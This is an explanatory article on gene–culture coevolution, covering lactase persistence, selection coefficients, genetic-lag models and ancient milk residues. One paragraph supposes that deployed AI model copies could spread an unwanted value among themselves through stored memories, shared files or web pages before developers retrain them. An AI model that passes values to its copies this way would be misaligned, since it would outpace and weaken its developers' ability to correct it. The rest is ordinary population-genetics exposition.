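# Gene–culture coevolution and the lag of genetic selection behind cultural change

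## Two kinds of inheritance and the question of speed

Gene–culture coevolution is change in which a learned practice alters selection on genes, and genes in turn alter what people learn or how much they benefit from it. Dairying is the textbook case. A herder can learn milking from a neighbour in a season, and a whole village can take it up within a few years. But most adults make too little lactase, the enzyme that breaks down milk sugar, and a large helping of fresh milk can make them ill. Some people carry a genetic variant that keeps them producing lactase throughout life, a trait called lactase persistence. The variant is now common where people have kept dairy animals for a long time, but it took thousands of years to become so. Since the 1970s, biologists have argued about what happens during this lag, particularly whether genes eventually restrain cultural change or are themselves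 changed by it.

### Alleles, fitness and heritability

An allele is one of the alternative versions of a gene or DNA site. People have two copies of most genes, one from each parent, so a person can carry two, one or no copies of the persistence allele. According to Feldman and Laland's 1996 review of the field, *Gene-culture coevolutionary theory*, one copy is probably enough for persistence. For questions of speed, genetic evolution can be defined narrowly as a change in how common an allele is from one generation to the next. A generation is the typical gap between a parent's birth and a child's. Feldman and Laland count 6,000 years of milk use as about 300 generations, or 20 years each, while other authors use 25 or 30 years.

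Fitness means reproductive success relative to others in the population, and has nothing directly to do with health. Feldman and Laland give the example of parents who want three sons for every daughter, reach that ratio by letting daughters die, and have no further children to replace them. Starting from equal numbers of boys and girls, these parents lose two in three daughters, and so raise only two-thirds as many children as parents with no sex preference. Their relative fitness is 0.667, which Feldman and Laland call unusually strong selection.

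The selection coefficient, written *s*, expresses the same kind of difference for an allele: its proportional reproductive advantage per generation. If *s* is 0.01, carriers leave 101 children where other people leave 100. That sounds like nothing, and for a long while it nearly is. A rare allele with a 1 per cent advantage needs about 70 generations to double its share of the population, or 1,400 years at 20 years each. (Geneticists define *s* in slightly different ways, for instance per copy of the allele or per person carrying it, so two published figures may not be comparable as they stand.)

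Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences between its members. It does not measure how "genetic" the trait is, and a change in culture can alter it without any change in genes. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2010), in *Gene–Culture Coevolution in the Age of Genomics*, cite studies of Danish twins in which the heritability of the number of children people have was negligible among those who lived before the great fall in birth rates, and appreciable in later cohorts. They suggest that the earlier culture pushed nearly everyone towards a large family, so small genetic differences had little effect on how many children people had. Once that pressure lifted, the differences began to affect family size, and selection could act on them.

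Estimates of heritability also depend heavily on the model used. Feldman and Laland describe work by Otto, Christiansen and Feldman, who fitted several models to family correlations in IQ from 111 studies. They estimated heritability at around 0.3, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 from twin data alone. No model fitted all the data well unless it allowed identical twins raised apart to share some of their environment.

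### Learning from parents and learning from anyone

Richerson and Boyd, in *Culture Is Essential*, define culture as information that affects behaviour and that individuals get from other members of their species through teaching, imitation or other social means. The definition covers values as well as techniques. Their opening example is the code of honour in the American South, which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen traced to settlers from herding societies, where the law was far away and a man protected his animals by being known to fight. Nisbett and Cohen tested students at the University of Michigan, none of whom had herds to protect. An accomplice bumped into some of the students and insulted them, and then a very large football player walked towards each student down a narrow corridor. Insulted southerners gave way at three feet, while other southerners stepped aside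 at nine. Northerners gave way at six feet whether or not they had been insulted.

A child who picks up such a code from its parents has learned it by vertical transmission. Learning from people outside the family is horizontal transmission. (Specialists often keep "horizontal" for learning from peers and call learning from unrelated elders "oblique". For questions of speed the difference is small, since in neither case need the learner be the teacher's child.)

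The lag depends on this distinction. Suppose ten people in a village of 1,000 have a habit that leaves them with a tenth fewer children. If only their own children can learn it, the ten become nine in the next generation, then about eight, and the habit eventually dies out. If each person with the habit also teaches one unrelated person, the ten become 18, then about 32. The habit still reduces family size by the same proportion, but it spreads because its growth no longer depends only on how many children those people have.

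Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman showed formally in 1981 that a behaviour that lowers fitness can become more common if people adopt it from one another regularly enough. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson reached a similar result for people who copy the successful and influential, and who pick up harmful habits along with useful ones. Feldman and Laland caution that in these same models social learning must increase fitness on the whole, or selection would never have favoured the capacity for it.

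It is much less clear how often real societies carry seriously harmful culture. Richerson and Boyd point to the Gebusi of New Guinea, who nearly died out because they killed one another as witches. The anthropologist William Irons finds that case persuasive but notes that it concerns one small group. Irons (2009) also argues in *The Intertwined Roles of Genes and Culture in Human Evolution* that witchcraft accusations may benefit the accusers by removing rivals, so a custom can be horrible without being maladaptive for the people who keep it going.

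The speed of cultural change is easier to document than the harm. Richerson and colleagues observe that people learn from a wide and shifting network of parents, siblings, peers and strangers, paying most attention to those who seem to be doing well, and that a good idea can spread through a population within one generation. When the American sweet potato reached the New Guinea highlands a few centuries ago, the population grew rapidly and social and economic life changed quickly. Over the same period, perhaps a dozen generations, an allele with a 1 per cent advantage might go from 8 per cent of the population to 9 per cent.

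### The leash

The quantitative study of gene–culture coevolution began in 1973, when Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman brought a simple model of cultural transmission into the dispute over nature and nurture. Their approach, which they set out at length in a 1981 book, extends population genetics by tracking the frequencies of combinations of a genotype and a learned trait, such as "carries the persistence allele and drinks milk", instead of genotypes alone. This lets a modeller assume that people adopt a trait for reasons unconnected with its effect on their fitness.

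Edward O. Wilson, the Harvard biologist who founded sociobiology, started instead with the influence of genes on culture. "The genes hold culture on a leash", he wrote in 1978, in a passage that the philosopher Holmes Rolston quotes in Metanexus' *Genes and the Adapted Mind*. Wilson allowed that the leash was very long, but held that values would inevitably be constrained according to their effects on the human gene pool. He then developed this idea into a theory with the physicist-turned-biologist Charles Lumsden. Lumsden and Wilson (1982), in *Précis of Genes, Mind, and Culture*, describe a circuit in which genes guide the growth of the brain and hormonal system, which in turn bias what people notice, remember and prefer. They call these biases epigenetic rules. The biases of many individuals add up to patterns of culture. People whose biases lead them to choices that help them survive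 and reproduce leave more descendants, and the underlying genes become more common.

Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book gave the rival picture its usual name, dual inheritance. This view treats culture as a second inheritance system, with its own forms of transmission and selection, that shapes genes as much as genes shape it. Historians of the field disagree about where Lumsden and Wilson fit. Buskes (2016), in *Light Will Be Thrown*, credits them, together with Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, with treating culture as an evolutionary force in its own right. Feldman and Laland class Lumsden and Wilson as sociobiologists and warn readers not to confuse their "gene–culture coevolution" with the field that now uses the name. The warning seems fair, because the two camps described similar-looking loops between genes and culture but disagreed about how much of culture genes explain.

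The leash attracted objections at once, some of the best in a BBC radio discussion of May 1982. *Genes, Mind and Culture* (Maddox, Wilson and colleagues, 1984) later printed the discussion. The philosopher Anthony Quinton pointed out that Lumsden and Wilson had written that even a complete lack of bias must have a genetic basis. In that case, he said, nothing could count against the theory. He compared this to crediting the police with the writing of nature poetry because they do nothing to stop it. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made a related point in The New York Review of Books in 1983, arguing that a culture on a one-foot leash differs in kind from a culture on a loose cord. He accepted all of Lumsden and Wilson's examples of universal biases, such as babies' liking for sugar and the human habit of sorting the spectrum into four basic colours, but thought they left culture almost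 entirely free. Rolston went further and argued that in a changing culture selection would favour teachability over any particular disposition.

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988) examined how much of this question general principles could settle. He modeled an imaginary species in which some animals work out for themselves how to behave, while others copy a member of the previous generation, which takes less effort. Copiers do well when they are rare, because nearly every animal they copy has just worked out how to behave. When every animal copies, none learns independently, and the information goes out of date until it is worthless. Selection therefore leads to a mixture in which copiers and independent learners are equally fit, and the species is no fitter than it would be without culture. So culture need not raise fitness, even though natural selection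 produced the capacity for it. But Rogers also found conditions under which the animals behave much as a purely genetic theory would predict, so biological limits on culture are not always negligible. How tightly genes constrain culture has to be determined empirically for each trait.

Timing also matters, because genetic selection that takes ten thousand years to act will not restrain a fashion. Gould asked how natural selection, which is slow, could help explain societies that rise and collapse within a few hundred years. In the radio discussion, Wilson answered with a "thousand year rule", under which some genetic evolution of the mind could easily happen within thirty or forty generations. John Turner, a geneticist on the same panel, replied that one could just as easily argue the reverse, and that very rapid cultural change should slow the genetic response almost to zero. He did not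 spell out the argument, but an allele that culture favours for only five generations hardly changes in frequency.

Richerson and colleagues argue that cultural change has usually come first and genetic change has followed, though they concede that this may not always be right. They note that the large modern human brain appeared perhaps 150,000 years before the elaborate tools and art of the Upper Palaeolithic, which is hard to explain if elaborate culture came first.

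### Three things called lag

The claim that genes lag behind culture can mean any of three things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

After the practice appears, there may be a *starting delay* during which the allele does not become more common. The useful mutation may not have happened yet, or the practice may be too patchy to make the allele spread. In the model of milk drinking that Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza published in 1989, if many children of milk users do not take up milk themselves, the persistence allele spreads only under very strong selection.

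*Spread time* is the number of generations an allele needs to go from rare to common once it has started to spread. It depends mainly on the selection coefficient, *s*. If a population already carries the favored allele when the practice arrives, there may be no starting delay, but the allele may still need hundreds of generations to become common.

The remaining sense is *standing distance*, how far a population's genes are at a given moment from what its present way of life would favour. If the way of life keeps changing, the distance need never close, however steadily the genes respond. Irons's account of modern low birth rates is of this kind. He treats them as a mismatch, in which motives that evolved in one environment misfire in another. (Boyd and Richerson prefer to explain them by the spread of maladaptive culture, so the example is open to dispute.)

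Much of the disagreement between Wilson and Turner goes away once we see that they were describing different situations. The thousand year rule concerns how long a gene takes to spread under constant selection pressure, while Turner was discussing selection whose target keeps changing, so both could be right. Learned behavior can also fall behind. Rogers's copiers act on outdated information, and the southern students still had habits suited to defending herds that their families had long since given up.

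Writers on artificial intelligence became interested in gene–culture coevolution because of an analogy with training AI models. Natural selection shaped human brains over many generations, and people then began passing habits and values to one another much faster than selection could change their genes. A developer trains an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well. Both processes shape a learner from outside, and such a process is usually called an outer optimizer. Once deployed, a model often runs as many copies at once, and these can leave text in stored memories, shared files or public web pages for other copies to read and act on. If an unwanted value spread that way, the developer could correct it by retraining, but the worry is that the correction would come late, as the genetic response to dairying did. Unlike natural selection, a developer can foresee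 a problem and decide to act faster.

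## Mathematical models of how fast genes can follow

Spread time is the easiest kind of genetic lag to calculate because it takes only one allele, one selection coefficient and a logarithm. Calculating standing distance requires a model with a moving target. Explaining why an allele may hardly spread at all, even when it would help its carriers, requires a model that includes both genes and culture.

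### One allele under steady selection

Take an allele with frequency *p*, so that a share *p* of all the copies of the gene in the population are this version. Suppose that for every copy the alternative version leaves in the next generation, this one leaves 1 + *s*. The ratio of favoured to unfavoured copies, *p*/(1 − *p*), is the allele's odds, and each generation multiplies the odds by 1 + *s*. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

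ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) rises by ln(1 + *s*) per generation, which is very nearly *s* when *s* is small.

An allele at 1 per cent has odds of 1 to 99, and the natural logarithm of those odds is −4.6. At 50 per cent the odds are even and the logarithm is zero. The logarithm therefore has to rise by 4.6, and it rises by *s* each generation. If *s* is 1.5 per cent, this takes about 306 generations, or 8,600 years at 28 years per generation. If *s* is 5 per cent, it takes 92 generations, or about 2,600 years.

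The spread of a cultural practice can follow the same equation, with time measured in years instead of generations. Suppose the practice's log-odds rise by 0.1 a year, which is roughly what happens if every ten people who have adopted it win over one more each year while it is still rare. This rate is only an illustration, since real practices spread at very different speeds. At this rate, the practice goes from 1 per cent to 50 per cent in 46 years. Fewer than two generations pass in that time, and the allele with a 1.5 per cent advantage rises from 1 per cent to about 1.02 per cent.

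The allele's rise is also very uneven. With *s* at 1.5 per cent, its frequency is about 4 per cent after 100 generations and 17 per cent after 200, then reaches 50 per cent after another 106. Someone who tested 50 people 2,800 years after selection began would expect about four of their 100 gene copies to be the allele, and might well conclude that it was barely spreading. The starting frequency matters just as much. Going from one copy in 10,000 to 1 per cent is another 4.6 units, so an allele that starts out that rare takes twice as long to reach 50 per cent.

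This assumes that every copy of the allele is equally useful, but a person's first copy may have a different effect from the second. An allele is dominant if one copy is enough to produce the trait and recessive if it takes two. The difference matters a great deal when the allele is rare. With random mating, if an allele has a frequency of 1 per cent, about 2 per cent of people carry one copy and only one person in 10,000 carries two. A dominant allele therefore helps nearly everyone who has it from the start, while 99 per cent of the copies of a recessive allele are in people who don't benefit from them.

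| Who has the advantage *s* | From 1% to 50% of copies, *s* = 1.5% | From 1% to 50% of copies, *s* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy adds *s* | 306 generations (8,600 years) | 92 generations (2,600 years) |
| Anyone with at least one copy (dominant) | 372 generations (10,400 years) | 112 generations (3,100 years) |
| Only people with two copies (recessive) | 6,840 generations (191,500 years) | 2,050 generations (57,500 years) |

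The log-odds of a dominant allele rise by about *s*(1 − *p*) per generation, so at first it spreads almost as fast as in the simple formula. It slows down later because more and more of the remaining copies of the alternative allele are in people who also carry the favoured allele and so already have the trait. For a recessive allele, the log-odds rise by about *sp* per generation, which is a hundredth of *s* when the allele's frequency is 1 per cent.

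Lactase persistence behaves more or less as a dominant trait. Khan (2006), in *Lactose tolerance, is it "dominant"?*, complains that "dominant" has become a rule of thumb that hides more than it explains, but he understands why a fellow blogger used it here. The main European mutation keeps the lactase gene switched on without altering the enzyme. Because one copy is usually enough for persistence, percentages that describe its spread depend on whether they count people or gene copies. When half of all copies are the persistence allele, three-quarters of people can digest milk.

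The calculation assumes a large, closed population with random mating, a constant *s*, and an allele that is already present. The last assumption leaves out much of the starting delay. A new mutation exists in one person, who may have no children or may pass on only the other copy of the gene. In a textbook approximation, the chance that a favourable mutation avoids being lost early in this way is about 2*s*, where *s* is the advantage of carrying a single copy. If *s* is 1.5 per cent, the chance is 3 in 100, so a population might have to produce the same mutation about thirty times before it became established.

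Real populations are not closed either. *Not by selection alone*, by Kasser, Lala and colleagues, criticises gene–culture research for concentrating on selection and neglecting migration and drift, the random change in allele frequencies from one generation to the next. It cites Simon and Coop, who compared ancient European DNA from about 5,000 years ago with modern samples. Migration, especially by herders from the steppe, and drift accounted for virtually all the change in allele frequencies across the genome. Selection on lactase was still one of the strongest cases known, but it affected only one small stretch of DNA. An allele can also become common in a region because its carriers moved there, perhaps with wagons and horses, so putting the whole rise into the formula above will give the wrong *s*.

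### A target that keeps moving

Most bodily traits depend on more than one gene. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (Pagel, Gardner and Meade, 2025) cites a figure of about 12,000 places in the genome that affect human height. Following each allele makes little sense for such a trait, so biologists follow the population's average and compare it with the optimum, the value that would be best in present conditions.

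Michael Lynch and Russell Lande worked out in 1993 what happens when the optimum moves by the same amount every generation, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch extended the analysis in 1995. Bürger and Krall (2004), in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*, set out the resulting theory. If the optimum does not move too fast, the population's average falls behind for a while and then follows at the same speed, at a fixed distance:

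lag = *k*(ω² + σp²)/σg²

- *k* is the distance the optimum moves per generation.
- σp² is the variance of the trait, a measure of how much individuals differ. Setting it to 1 means that all distances are in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread.
- σg² is the part of that variance that comes from inherited differences whose effects add up. With σp² at 1, it equals the heritability.
- ω² describes how forgiving selection is. An individual at distance *d* from the optimum has its chance of survival multiplied by exp(−*d*²/2ω²), so a large ω² means that a poor fit costs little.

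If σp² is 1, σg² is 0.3 and ω² is 20, someone one standard deviation from the optimum has a 2.5 per cent lower chance of surviving than someone at the optimum. At two standard deviations, the chance is nearly 10 per cent lower. The formula comes from balancing two changes. In each generation, selection closes a fraction σg²/(ω² + σp²) of the gap, which here is 0.3/21, or one-seventieth, while the optimum moves by *k*. The gap widens until one-seventieth of it equals *k*.

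If the optimum moves by 0.01 standard deviations a generation, the lag settles at 0.7 standard deviations, and if it moves ten times as fast, the lag settles at 7. Men's heights have a standard deviation of roughly 7 centimetres, so for height these lags would be about 5 centimetres and half a metre. The smaller lag reduces average survival by only about 1 per cent, so a population could stay that far behind for thousands of years without anyone noticing.

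The lag settles slowly, taking about 49 generations to reach half its final size and 160 to reach nine-tenths. For people, 160 generations is some 4,500 years, and culture would have to keep pushing in the same direction at the same speed throughout. Once the pushing stops, the lag shrinks at the same slow rate. If farming had shifted some optimum by two standard deviations and then left it there, the average would still be one standard deviation short after 49 generations and half a standard deviation short after 97.

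A lag of 7 raises another problem, because the population would probably not be there to show it. Average survival at that distance is about 30 per cent. In Bürger and Krall's model each individual has *b* offspring before selection, which means 2*b* per couple, and numbers hold up only if at least one in *b* survives. That sets a critical rate of change, above which the lag grows until the population can no longer replace itself:

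critical *k* ≈ σg² √(2 ln *b*/(ω² + σe²))

Here σe² is the variance that does not come from genes, which is 0.7 in the example. If couples have four offspring, so that *b* is 2, the critical rate is about 0.08 standard deviations per generation, and an optimum that moves by 0.1 moves too fast for the population to survive. With eight offspring per couple, the critical rate rises to 0.11 and the population barely survives.

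A population can exceed the critical rate for a long time without shrinking. Bürger and Krall divide the process of extinction into two phases. In the first, survival falls but there are still enough young to fill every place, so numbers stay level. This phase lasts about 100 generations in the example with four offspring per couple and a shift of 0.1. In the second phase, which is usually much shorter, survivors drop below replacement and the population collapses. Pagel and colleagues similarly warn ecologists that a species changing steadily as the climate warms may still be falling further behind each year.

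How fast a real population can evolve depends mostly on its genetic variance, σg², which the example fixed at 0.3. Bürger and Lynch thought the maximum rate was typically about 0.1 standard deviations per generation, though they speculated that it might be as low as 0.01. Pagel and colleagues tried to narrow this down by simulating about 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals each. They drew the heritability, the variance and the supply of new mutations from surveys of wild species. Each population first spent 10,000 generations with a fixed optimum, so that its genetic variance reflected a balance between mutation and selection, before the optimum began to move.

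Only 5 per cent of the populations were still keeping up after 240,000 generations, at a median speed of 0.03 standard deviations per generation. These survivors had about twice the usual supply of new mutations, and when Pagel and colleagues corrected for that, the median fell to 0.019. They conclude that most species can sustain no more than 0.02 to 0.04. Laboratory selection has produced much faster change, raising the number of bristles on fruit flies by about 0.2 standard deviations per generation for 75 to 90 generations. But such experiments typically discard 80 to 95 per cent of the animals each generation and then restore the population to its full size, whereas wild animals and people have no breeder to restore their numbers.

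These limits apply only partly to human culture. A population of 1,000 is small by the standards of the last few thousand years. Bürger and Krall found that in populations of more than a few hundred, genetic variance increases once the optimum starts to move, which speeds up the response. But many genes affect several traits, and in their simulations populations died out sooner when the genes that had to change also influenced a second trait that was already at its best value.

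The larger difference is that a new practice often moves the optimum and feeds more children at the same time, whereas a warming climate only makes life harder. Farming, for example, may have left people's bodies far from the optimum for a grain diet while also raising the number of children who survived. More surviving children means a higher *b* in the formula. The critical rate therefore suggests that a population can persist at a large standing distance from the optimum, provided the practice that causes the distance lets enough additional children survive to offset the harm. It gives no reason to expect that fast cultural change will drive a population to extinction.

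Cultural change can also reverse direction. Bürger and Krall's results for an optimum that swings back and forth support John Turner's point that rapid cultural change slows the genetic response. A population with plenty of genetic variance can follow slow swings and lasts longer as a result. Extra variance doesn't help when the optimum returns every few generations, and the population then does best if its average trait stays where it is.

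In *Cultural evolution shaped human's uniquely sensitive disgust avoidance*, Dalmaijer and Armstrong (2020) simulated 100,000 years of genetic and cultural change in a single trait, disgust. People in the simulation could eat contaminated food and risk illness, or refuse it and risk hunger. Each person's disgust was the average of an inherited component, which depended on ten genes, and a learned component, which was copied with small errors from their parents or from the previous generation at large. As contamination became more common and more deadly, both components shifted towards greater disgust, but the learned one shifted faster, even when children copied the previous generation at large rather than their parents. The genetic shift was largest in populations that began with high genetic variance, as expected from the lag formula. The simulation cannot show that human disgust evolved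 this way, since Dalmaijer and Armstrong chose the copying rules and started the learned component close to zero. They also had genes and culture respond to the same food without directly affecting each other.

### Milk drinking and lactase together

In the models so far, the selection pressure is set from outside the model. For lactase persistence, it comes from the habit of drinking milk, which itself changes over time. Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009) point out in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* that persistence is unlikely to be an advantage without a supply of fresh milk. If only a fifth of the people who carry the allele drink milk, the allele's average advantage is a fifth of what it would be if they all did.

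Kenichi Aoki published the first joint model in 1986 and allowed for chance as well as selection. Aoki (1987), in *Adult lactose absorption and milk use from the standpoint of gene-culture theory*, then calculated how long the genetic change would take at different strengths of selection. He concluded that selection must have been strong if it did the job in the 6,000 years since people were then thought to have started using milk. The single-allele formula shows why. In some dairying populations more than 90 per cent of adults can digest lactose. For a dominant allele to get from 1 per cent of copies to that point in 300 generations, *s* has to be about 2.5 per cent, even if everybody drinks milk from the first day. If the allele starts at one copy in 10,000, *s* has to be about 4 per cent. (Estimates from actual DNA vary a good deal.)

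Aoki also reviewed evidence on what the advantage might be. People who digest lactose absorb calcium better when lactose is present, so non-digesters may have been more prone to bone disease in northern Europe. That would make *s* larger in some places than in others. He also suggested that digesters and non-digesters may differ in how much they like milk, at least where non-digesters are the majority. In that case the allele would help spread the habit of drinking milk as well as benefit from it.

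In a 1989 chapter, *On the theory of evolution under genetic and cultural transmission*, Marcus Feldman and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza built on Aoki's work. They followed a gene with two alleles, *A* for lactase persistence and *a* for the ordinary version. The three genotypes (*AA*, *Aa* and *aa*), each with milk drinkers and non-drinkers, make six kinds of people. Because one copy of *A* is enough for persistence, the calculation needs only four groups: drinkers and non-drinkers, with and without *A*. Genotype affected both how much a person gained from milk and how likely they were to become a drinker.

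According to Feldman and Laland, whether the allele *A* spread depended critically on how likely the children of milk drinkers were to drink milk themselves. If nearly all of them did, *A* often reached a high frequency within 300 generations when it gave a substantial advantage. Otherwise, it usually needed very strong selection to do so. The starting frequency of *A* also mattered a great deal. Over a broad range of conditions, the allele failed to spread even though it helped milk drinkers who carried it.

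Why should a few lapsed milk drinkers matter so much? An older and simpler model makes this easier to see. Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza (1976), in *Cultural and Biological Evolutionary Processes, Selection for a Trait under Complex Transmission*, considered a skill that children learn from one parent. Skilled people survive better by a factor of 1 + *s*, and a skilled parent fails to pass the skill on with probability *N*. In the version that matters here, unskilled parents never have skilled children. If everyone has the same capacity to learn, the skill lasts only if

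(1 + *s*)(1 − *N*) > 1.

For the skill to persist, the extra children of skilled parents must at least make up for the children who fail to learn. When they do, the share of skilled people settles at ((1 + *s*)(1 − *N*) − 1)/*s*. If the skill gives a 5 per cent advantage, 79 per cent of the population stays skilled at a failure rate of 1 per cent, and 58 per cent at a failure rate of 2 per cent. At a failure rate of 5 per cent, the skill dies out. Even when families hand down a habit with 95 per cent reliability, the small losses in each generation add up to nearly everything over a hundred generations.

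Milk is harder to keep going than such a skill, because at first almost nobody benefits from it in this way. Imagine a village where everyone drinks milk, each child learns from one parent, and no family that gives up ever starts again. Carriers of *A* who drink milk have a 5 per cent advantage, and *A* begins at 1 per cent of copies. A rough calculation then gives the following:

- If 1 per cent of drinkers' children give up milk in each generation, milk drinking falls to just under half the population. By then *A* is common enough for the extra children of its carriers to make up the losses. Milk drinking recovers, and *A* passes 50 per cent after nearly 200 generations, compared with 112 if everyone had kept drinking.
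- If 2 per cent give up, milk drinking fades away before enough people have the allele, and *A* stalls at less than a fifth of copies. But if *A* had started at 10 per cent, it would have rescued the habit and both would have lasted.
- If 5 per cent give up, milk drinking disappears and *A* is left at about 3 per cent.

The assumption that no family ever resumes drinking milk is strict and unlikely to hold in real villages, where people who have given up milk can see their neighbours drinking it. Even a little horizontal transmission, or learning from unrelated people, would replenish the number of drinkers in every generation. Such learning is often blamed for maladaptive culture, but here it would maintain the selection pressure long enough for the allele to spread.

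Feldman and Laland report that culture typically slowed the genetic response in the milk model, but they also describe a case in which it could either slow or speed up the response. Kumm, Laland and Feldman modelled parents who act on a preference for sons, and a gene that affects the proportion of boys conceived. When both the preference and the gene varied, each kept responding to changes in the other, so their frequencies oscillated and the population took several thousand generations to reach equilibrium. When every parent had the preference, the gene's frequency changed substantially within a handful of generations, because a universal custom puts the whole population under the same constant selection pressure.

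The same outward preference for sons could also drive genetic change in either direction, depending on whether parents had more children to replace the daughters they lost. If they did, selection favoured genes for conceiving girls, because sons were in surplus and not all of them would find a wife, so a family with more daughters had more grandchildren. If they stopped with a smaller family instead, selection favoured genes for conceiving boys, because parents who conceived more boys lost fewer children in reaching the balance they wanted.

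Culture speeds genetic change when a practice spreads quickly to nearly everyone, makes a large difference to how many children people raise, and then persists. But even a practice that takes 46 years to reach half the population reaches 99 per cent in another 46, about three generations after it started. An allele that needs 92 generations to become common would spread almost as fast as if everyone had adopted the practice at once.

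Culture can also relieve selection pressure without people abandoning any practice. Cheese and yoghurt contain less lactose than fresh milk. Suppose the lactase persistence allele gives a 5 per cent advantage to people who drink their milk fresh, but only 1 per cent once the village has learned to ferment most of it. The time the allele takes to rise in frequency from 1 per cent to 50 per cent then increases from 92 generations to 460. Clothing, fire and shelter similarly weaken selection for genes that help people cope with cold. In all these cases, one practice creates a problem or an opportunity, and another deals with it long before genetic change could.

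A selective advantage of 5 per cent lasting 40 generations, or more than a thousand years, raises an allele's frequency from 1 per cent to 7 per cent. If selection then stops completely, the frequency stays roughly there, apart from random drift. This is one reason geneticists might find many alleles in modern populations that selection has moved only part of the way to fixation.

### A costly habit that spreads sideways

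Genes and culture evolve in the same direction in the case of milk drinking, differing only in speed, because milk helps those who can digest it. Marriott and Chebib (2016), in *Modeling the Evolution of Gene-Culture Divergence*, argue that a good model must also let them evolve in opposite directions. Their examples include priests' vows of celibacy and the Shakers, a celibate religious sect dating from the 1770s.

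Suppose a habit reduces the number of children people raise by a fraction *c*. Their children all learn it, and each of these children later passes it to *b* unrelated people, where *b* is now the number of converts and has nothing to do with offspring. While the habit is rare, each generation multiplies the number of people who have it by (1 − *c*)(1 + *b*), and the habit spreads if

(1 − *c*)(1 + *b*) > 1.

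In the village of 1,000, people with the harmful habit lost a tenth of their children and made one convert each, so the habit's multiplier was 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. A much more damaging habit can still spread. If *c* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.5, people with the habit lose three children in ten and only half of them make a convert, which gives a multiplier of 0.7 × 1.5, or 1.05.

Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza covered the case without converts in 1976, and what happens to the genes is rather odd. While a harmful trait lasts, selection favours alleles that make children worse at learning it. Once it has gone, those alleles have nothing left to do, and any frequency they happen to have reached is an equilibrium. Their equations apply to infections as well as skills, and the comparison with infection is apt once a habit starts to spread between families. (Richerson and colleagues list epidemiology among the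 fields from which modellers of culture have borrowed.)

With a multiplier of 1.05, the habit takes about 70 generations to spread from 1 per cent of the population to half, if converts become harder to find as fewer people are left to convert. If each person with the habit makes one convert instead of half a convert, it takes 12 generations. The habit eventually takes over completely. When nearly everyone has it, those without it raise 1.43 times as many children as the rest, but half of these children pick it up from someone else. That leaves 0.71 people without the habit for every 1 in the previous generation.

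An allele might then arise that makes its bearers 10 percentage points less likely to adopt the habit. If half of other people adopt it, 40 per cent of bearers do. Other people then have an average fitness of 1 − 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.85, and bearers have 0.88, an advantage of 3.5 per cent. This advantage varies with how common the habit is, but stays at around 3 to 4 per cent. People who adopt the habit have 30 per cent fewer children, and the allele's advantage is about a tenth of that because it changes the behaviour of only one bearer in ten.

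With a selective advantage of 3 to 4 per cent, the allele needs 115 to 153 generations, or 3,200 to 4,300 years, to rise from a frequency of 1 per cent to 50 per cent. This estimate is optimistic, because selection for the allele is weak until the habit is common. When only 1 per cent of people adopt the habit, the allele cannot lower its bearers' chance of adopting it by 10 percentage points. Even at a frequency of 50 per cent, the allele will not have reduced the habit much, because most of its bearers still adopt it.

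The result is very sensitive to those 10 points. If everyone else has the habit and an allele halves the chance of adopting it, the allele makes the same rise in frequency in about 24 generations. An allele that gave complete immunity would take 13. So a harmful habit can spread much faster than genes can respond only if no single allele has much effect on whether people adopt it. That is probably true of most learned behaviour, since a person's openness to a custom or creed is likely to depend on many genes, each with a tiny effect. But this is an assumption about human genetics that the calculation does not test.

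The model also tracks only percentages, not population size. Suppose couples without the habit raise 2.4 children and couples with it raise 1.68. Once the habit has taken over, the population loses about a sixth of its members every generation, and it would be almost gone before the allele became common. If couples without the habit raised three children instead, the population could survive indefinitely with the same habit.

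The Shakers show another limit of the formula. They had no children, so *c* was 1 and (1 − *c*)(1 + *b*) is zero however many converts they made, which implies that they could never have grown. In the model, people first learn the habit from their parents and then spread it, whereas a celibate sect recruits other people's children directly. A version that fits the Shakers would have to count converts per adult member, and such a sect lasts as long as each adult brings in at least one replacement.

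The model also leaves out people who notice the harm. People who see their neighbours' families shrinking can warn their own and other people's children against the habit. These warnings travel by the same routes as the habit and might spread just as fast, without any change in genes.

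## Ancient DNA and pottery: lactase persistence in Europe

Lactase in the lining of the small intestine splits lactose, the sugar in milk, into two smaller sugars that the body can absorb. Nearly all babies make lactase, but in most people, as in other mammals, production falls after weaning. Adults who make too little can still drink milk, but much of the lactose then reaches the large intestine, where bacteria ferment it. The usual results are wind, cramps and diarrhoea.

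In Europeans, whether lactase production falls depends largely on a single letter of DNA. It lies 13,910 letters from the start of the lactase gene, inside a neighbouring gene, and people who keep making lactase have a T there instead of the ancestral C. Geneticists call this allele −13910*T. In many African and Middle Eastern herders, persistence comes from different alleles nearby. In the surveys that Itan and colleagues collected, the T allele makes up 73 to 95 per cent of gene copies in the British Isles and Scandinavia, 56 to 67 per cent in central and western Europe, and 6 to 36 per cent in the south and east.

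Lactase persistence in Europe depends largely on a change to one letter of DNA, which geneticists can look for in ancient bone, while chemists can look for traces of milk in broken pots. Few other proposed cases of gene–culture coevolution have left datable remains of both the practice and the allele.

### Milk came first

Herders in southwest Asia were probably milking sheep and goats by the ninth millennium BC, judging by the ages at which they slaughtered the animals. The oldest chemical evidence of milk use comes from seventh-millennium BC pots in northwest Anatolia. Unglazed clay soaks up fat and can hold it for thousands of years. Chemists extract two fatty acids from the clay and compare their carbon isotope ratios, which differ more in the milk fat of cattle, sheep and goats than in the animals' body fat.

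*Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (Evershed et al., 2022) combines published results of this kind with data from 188 new sites. Its 13,181 potsherds yielded 6,899 animal-fat residues from 554 sites, dating from 7000 BC to AD 1500. Milk residues appeared almost everywhere people farmed, usually from the start of farming. In southern Britain, milk use was high as soon as farmers arrived and then slowly declined. Throughout prehistory, central Europeans used less milk than people to their north, west and southeast. Greece is an exception, with almost no milk in more than 190 residues, though Greek farmers may have kept their milk in something other than pots.

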